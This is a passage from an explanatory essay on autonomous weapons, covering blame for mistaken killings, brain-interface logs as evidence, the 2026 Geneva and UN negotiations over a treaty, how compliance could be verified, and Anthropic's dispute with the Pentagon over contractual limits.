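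In 2016 the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied that people accept similar gaps elsewhere. Engineers design a bridge to withstand floods up to a certain size. If a larger flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is to blame, but somebody is still responsible for choosing that size. A government could likewise set a maximum error rate for a weapon and answer for its choice. The comparison is useful, but people who use a bridge benefit from it, while the farmer gets nothing from a display that protects the soldier. Simpson and Müller accept that the risk must be fair and think some weapons could meet that condition.

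Such gaps existed in war before software. A soldier without a display who mistook the spade for a rifle in poor light might be just as innocent. Most threat detectors also differ from the machines Matthias had in mind, because engineers can stop the software learning before they deliver it and then measure how often it errs. But one fault in a shared display can cause more deaths. A frightened soldier's mistake is her own, while a bad threshold can mark farmers as threats for every patrol in a province, and each soldier may then make an honest mistake.

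The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite outcome. She uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The phrase refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A 2018 crash in Arizona fits this description. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road, after its software had repeatedly misclassified her. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber. The safety driver, whom investigators found had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

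White had made much the same point about weapons. A rule that holds whoever was closest to the crime responsible puts too much blame on the operator, who is only the last person to act, when a faulty sensor or algorithm may be the cause. Both problems can arise from one death. A court might find nobody guilty of killing the farmer, while the army ends the soldier's career and keeps using the display. Looking for only two seconds would count against her, even if her training had taught her to trust the marker.

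### Brain records as evidence

Which of these people deserves blame often depends on facts that nobody has recorded. Nasu (2025) observes that even flagrant violations are hard to prove in war. Gielas points out that with a brain interface, it is also hard to tell whether a death came from the user's intention, a broken device or software that misread the signal.

Gielas suggests that a passive interface could log a soldier's stress and mental load, which could help investigators judge whether an action was deliberate and informed. If the log showed that the soldier was exhausted, an investigator might look at the officer who had kept her on watch for 20 hours.

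Such a log would be weaker evidence of what she intended. Software would have to interpret it, and that software could make the same mistake as the software that fired the gun. Investigators would need the raw signal so that someone else could analyse it independently. For the helmet display, they could learn much of what they need without brain data. A record of the video, the marker, how long she had watched and when she fired would show that she looked for two seconds and that the word "threat" appeared before she had seen the man.

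A brain log also exposes much more of the soldier's life than a video does. Gielas warns that armies could use it for surveillance or coercion, and that it intrudes on emotions and intentions that the right to privacy protects. A log that recorded her fear during a battle could affect her next promotion. White asks whether a court could use it against her. The Rome Statute protects an accused person from being forced to testify or confess, and a record of her thoughts is arguably a kind of testimony. American courts have allowed the police to take a suspect's blood without consent but have been stricter about surgery. Those cases don't settle how judges would treat a record that a soldier's own equipment made as part of her job.

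### Whether a soldier can refuse

Gielas calls for careful consent procedures, but consent means less in an army than in a hospital because soldiers generally have to use the equipment they are given. American military law presumes that an order is lawful, and soldiers disobey at their own risk unless the order is plainly criminal. An order to wear a helmet display does not fall under that exception.

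She would have a better case against a device that enters her body or is still experimental. American law generally requires informed consent for Pentagon-funded research on people, and only the president can waive a service member's right to refuse an unapproved drug. In 2004 a federal judge stopped the Pentagon's compulsory anthrax vaccinations because regulators had not properly approved the vaccine for that use. After regulators did so, the Pentagon made it compulsory again for some troops. This suggests that the right to refuse could shrink once a device is approved, although a brain implant is far more intrusive than an injection because it requires surgery. No army is known to have published a rule on whether its soldiers may refuse a brain implant.

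A soldier could also refuse Mode B on the ground that it is unlawful, as Koecke argues. But she would probably have to defend that contested legal argument before a court-martial, and she would most likely lose if her government's reviewers had approved the gun.

Whether the soldier was free to refuse the gun also affects who should answer for the farmer's death. Decina chose to drive. If the soldier likewise volunteered for the gun, knew its error rate and switched it on near a village, it is fair to judge her by that choice. If an officer ordered her to wear it and decided when it was active, the choice was his, and a court should examine his knowledge of its errors rather than hers.

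## Whether states can agree on a rule and check that it is kept

No treaty deals specifically with weapons that pick their own targets or their own moment to fire, so a court judging an officer who ordered a soldier to wear a gun like Koecke's Mode B would have to rely on the general law of war. In 2026 governments had their best chance so far to start writing such a treaty.

### What the experts cut in September

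The Group of Governmental Experts met in Geneva from 31 August to finish the text it had worked on for three years. A South Korean peace campaigner who attended describes the week in OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*. The chair opened by telling delegates that they had 30 hours left. On the last day they met behind closed doors until about three in the morning. The text was adopted on 5 September, but its official adoption date is the 4th because the chair had proposed stopping the clock.

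In March, according to the peace organisation WILPF, Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree" of deletions, and the final days went much that way. The Washington Post reported that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours on the text in closed session, each with around ten lawyers, according to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. Besides the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, the Post's report and Human Rights Watch between them list these cuts:

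- the reference to ethical considerations
- references to the design and development of weapons, which leaves less to hold against a state that has built a weapon but not yet used it
- references to international law other than humanitarian law, which leaves out the human rights law that governs policing
- a provision that a person check certain targets identified by AI before a strike

The United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, led the push for the looser word order, "control and human judgment". Egypt objected without success, but Ireland and Norway got a sentence added stating that people must judge which measures the law requires and carry them out, no matter how an army exercises control.

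Austria told a preparatory meeting afterwards that the result was "quite below our expectations" and complained of last-minute changes by a few delegations, according to the United Nations transcript. Austria still wanted to use the text as the basis for a treaty. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that the experts' group should remain a forum for discussion.

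### A vote in New York

In October, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, in a statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

Support in the UN General Assembly has barely changed in three years, while the resolutions have become more demanding. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that led to a round of consultations, with only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against, as Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports. A year later the vote was 164 to 6. In that resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the Assembly asked the CCW's members to complete their text "with a view to future negotiations". The United States voted yes in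 2023 and 2024 but no in 2025, according to OhmyNews' *AI 살상무기, 투명하게 고약한 러시아와 매끄러운 궤변 미국*.

A vote in New York commits a government to very little. South Korea, for example, voted for the 2025 resolution and then supported a non-binding document in Geneva. Fewer states have asked for a treaty in the Geneva talks, though their number has grown fast. In September 2025, 42 states declared that regulation was urgent (Creutz 2026, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*). A year later, 76 supported moving to negotiations, and campaigners counted more than 95 during the November conference.

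### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, opened on 16 November with rival proposals. The United States had proposed five more years of expert talks, at ten days a year, leading to a non-binding document in 2031. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new binding protocol.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning. It objected to the speaking rights of observers, above all the European Union, which it accused of using its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia had forced the CCW's annual meeting into informal sessions in the same way two years earlier (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Delegates again met informally, without cameras.

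Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) follows the wording through the week. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, also said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

| When | Wording under discussion |
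|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
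| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Under the deal that states announced, the experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend a legal form, which could be a binding protocol or optional guidelines.

This is a weak mandate, but it goes further than the earlier ones. In 2021 states told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). Now they want the instrument itself. The United States also asked for five years but accepted two. But any state can still reject the result in 2028, including one that joined the consensus only because the mandate was weak.

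### Where France and Germany stood

Press accounts conflict on the positions of France and Germany, two of Europe's largest military powers. WGCU listed both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Politico reported that France had called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts and that Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

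Germany's own statement explains most of the difference between the two press accounts, which can both be right because one describes what Germany wanted and the other what it would accept. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a repost of a heise online report, reports that the Foreign Office said it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol that could win consensus but did not rule out supporting another mandate. ZDFheute's *Killerroboter* likewise reports that Berlin favoured a binding treaty before the conference and made clear during it that it would accept less.

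The evidence on France is second-hand. It comes from the German Foreign Office, which named France as a partner in a two-tier approach that would ban weapons that are entirely beyond human control and regulate others. This approach could take the form of a hybrid document, with a binding ban and some non-binding regulations, but the German statement does not prove that France meant this.

### Consensus and the ways around it

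The CCW adopts such proposals only if no state objects, so a single government can block what 127 others want. Russia used this power most openly in November, but two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. "Some people hide behind Russia," the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters.

The rule's one real advantage is that an agreement reached under it is likely to include the armies that matter most. In September, Russia, Britain and China spoke in favour of keeping the work in the CCW. Its members agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, and the United States, Russia and China joined that protocol. The ICRC (2026) cites the ban as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before it spreads. The ban is a less encouraging precedent for autonomous weapons, since few armies had much use for a laser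 that blinded people, while many now want drones that keep working when the enemy jams the radio.

States frustrated with the CCW have twice negotiated a treaty outside it. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada gathered willing governments and had a treaty ready for signature in Ottawa by December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after 2006, which led to a treaty in 2008. Neither process let states that wanted to keep the weapon veto the treaty.

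The General Assembly offers another way, because it decides by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty at a conference that required consensus, and its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days. The Assembly also includes states outside the CCW and could take up policing and human rights law, which the September text leaves out. Officials from 96 countries came to its first consultations on autonomous weapons, in May 2025. Russia calls such parallel forums counterproductive.

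### A treaty without the main producers

Supporters of a treaty without the United States and Russia point to the mine treaty's effect on countries that never joined. The United States stayed out, yet over the years it stopped laying the mines and reduced its stocks. A ban hurts sales of a weapon and makes it awkward to use beside allies who have renounced it. It also gives lawyers and parliaments in other countries a definite rule to cite, and hesitant governments can join later.

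The first argument against such a treaty is that it would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons. In its November paper, the United States warned that a treaty binding only some states would fragment the rules. A country that gave up autonomous drones might also face a neighbour that had kept them. The mine treaty has already faced this problem. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from it after Russia's invasion of Ukraine because they wanted mines for their own borders. In 2024 the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

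Much therefore depends on whether a treaty could attach the same shame to autonomous weapons. People can condemn a government for using a forbidden weapon only if they can find out that it did. Mines leave injuries that show what caused them and fragments that investigators can trace to a factory. But a drone strike leaves the same injuries whether the drone or its pilot chose the target.

Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that a "ban or bust" attitude may hide points on which governments already agree. But voluntary commitments are losing support. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a non-binding plan on the military use of AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, signed its successor, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons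 Guardrails*.

### Inspecting a weapon that differs only in software

A rule that a human must approve each target is hard to verify because compliance can depend on software alone. Two drones from the same production line can have the same camera, processor, radio and warhead, even though one waits for its operator to approve each target and the other does not. An inspector could not tell which was which by examining the hardware. If she could read the software, she would see the difference, but the army could load another version as soon as she left. Missile treaties are easier to verify because inspectors can count launchers, and a state needs months or years to build more.

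Hardware can still reveal some violations. A drone with no radio receiver and no cable cannot take orders after launch, so if it hunts for targets in flight, it does so unsupervised. But having a radio doesn't show that anybody used it. The number of operators is another clue. If an operator needs five seconds to check each target, she can approve at most 12 a minute, so a unit whose drones hit 100 separate targets in one minute would need at least nine operators. If it had only two, they approved targets in batches or did not approve them at all.

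The chair's view that a weapon's capability determines whether it meets the definition would help inspectors, who would not have to prove how an army had used the weapon. But the definition would also cover many weapons that armies intend to supervise, such as drones that could attack unsupervised after a change of settings, and those armies' governments would resist any strict rule on the category.

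A treaty is possible without inspections. The CCW has no inspectors for its existing protocols, and the mine treaty relies mainly on governments' annual reports and on campaigners who check them. This works tolerably because people eventually find the mines. For autonomous weapons, governments would have to rely on records that the weapon's user creates and keeps.

Test records could show how often a weapon misidentifies people and whether it stops when its link fails. They would help states check a rule against unpredictable weapons, but an enemy could also use them to learn how to fool the detector. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) identifies this fear as an obstacle to agreement on military AI in general. On the evening of 30 September, Türkiye stated that nothing in the text requires states to share source code or training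 data, according to the United Nations transcript. A neutral laboratory could run secret tests and publish only whether a weapon had passed, but each software update would make the result out of date, and governments would have to trust the laboratory with their weapons.

*What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) recommends wider partnerships for testing AI. American regulators already require companies that put self-driving cars on public roads to report crashes. At the summit in Spain, some participants hoped for an international database of incidents with military AI, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*. But an army that hides a mistaken strike in a remote valley is much less likely to be caught than a company that hides a crash, which usually involves witnesses and police. The database would therefore mostly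 collect the errors of governments that were already fairly open.

Logs come closest to providing the evidence needed to check compliance with a treaty. A log could record what the software proposed, what the operator saw, when she approved it and which version was running. An army would not want to publish its logs during a war, and it could alter them before an investigation. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, who support a ban on autonomous weapons, suggested that armies give an international body a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code calculated from the file that reveals nothing about its contents. If investigators later obtained the file, they could recalculate the code to check whether the file had been altered.

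The scheme can't recover a log that an army never made. A drone that explodes on its target has to transmit its record first, and jamming may prevent that. Even a genuine log is evidence only that somebody pressed a button. If an operator approved each of Lavender's proposals after twenty seconds, the log would be a complete record of human approval, though it would also include the time taken for each one.

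National weapon reviews under Article 36 do not establish whether a unit kept the supervised setting on, and Türkiye's statement left them to each state under its own obligations. They are therefore the weakest of these substitutes as a check on other governments, though if states published even a summary, outsiders could ask what the reviewers had tested and on whom.

Together, these records could help a government that intends to comply find its own mistakes, and could make false denials riskier. They would not stop a state determined to cheat. Opponents of a treaty can reasonably treat that as a serious defect, because the advantage gained by cheating might decide a battle. Supporters can answer that the law of war already forbids many things that no inspector can see in advance, including orders to take no prisoners.

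### An understanding between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi, whose countries have the largest AI industries, also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Neither government put that agreement in a written statement after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account of the talks, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

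In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. That commitment was narrow and clear, but "involved in military decisions" could mean that a person approves every shot or only that a general chose the area of attack. The first reading would contradict the April doctrine, in which the Pentagon foresees that American forces may need completely autonomous systems, and the second would forbid almost nothing that either army plans to do.

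The understanding may still be useful as a start. After an earlier summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If a drone fired on the other side's ship, officials could use that channel to say that nobody had ordered it, though the other side would have no way to check.

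### Limits set by a supplier

Anthropic tried to set a limit by contract when it refused to drop its safeguards against the use of its AI in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might endanger military systems.

Courts have disagreed over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according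 to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

A supplier has some advantages over a treaty body. It knows its own software, can design it to refuse certain uses, and doesn't need Russia's consent. It can also restrict target-ranking software, which the Geneva definition leaves out. But a supplier's terms bind only its own customers, and the Pentagon can turn to a competitor that accepts "any lawful use". Drones can also recognise a man with a rifle using small detection programs that anyone can download, without a large language model.

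Limits set by suppliers also face a democratic objection, because voters can remove a government that sets bad rules for its army but can't remove a software company. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On that reasoning, the more effectively a supplier can enforce a limit on autonomous weapons, the stronger the Pentagon's case for excluding it.
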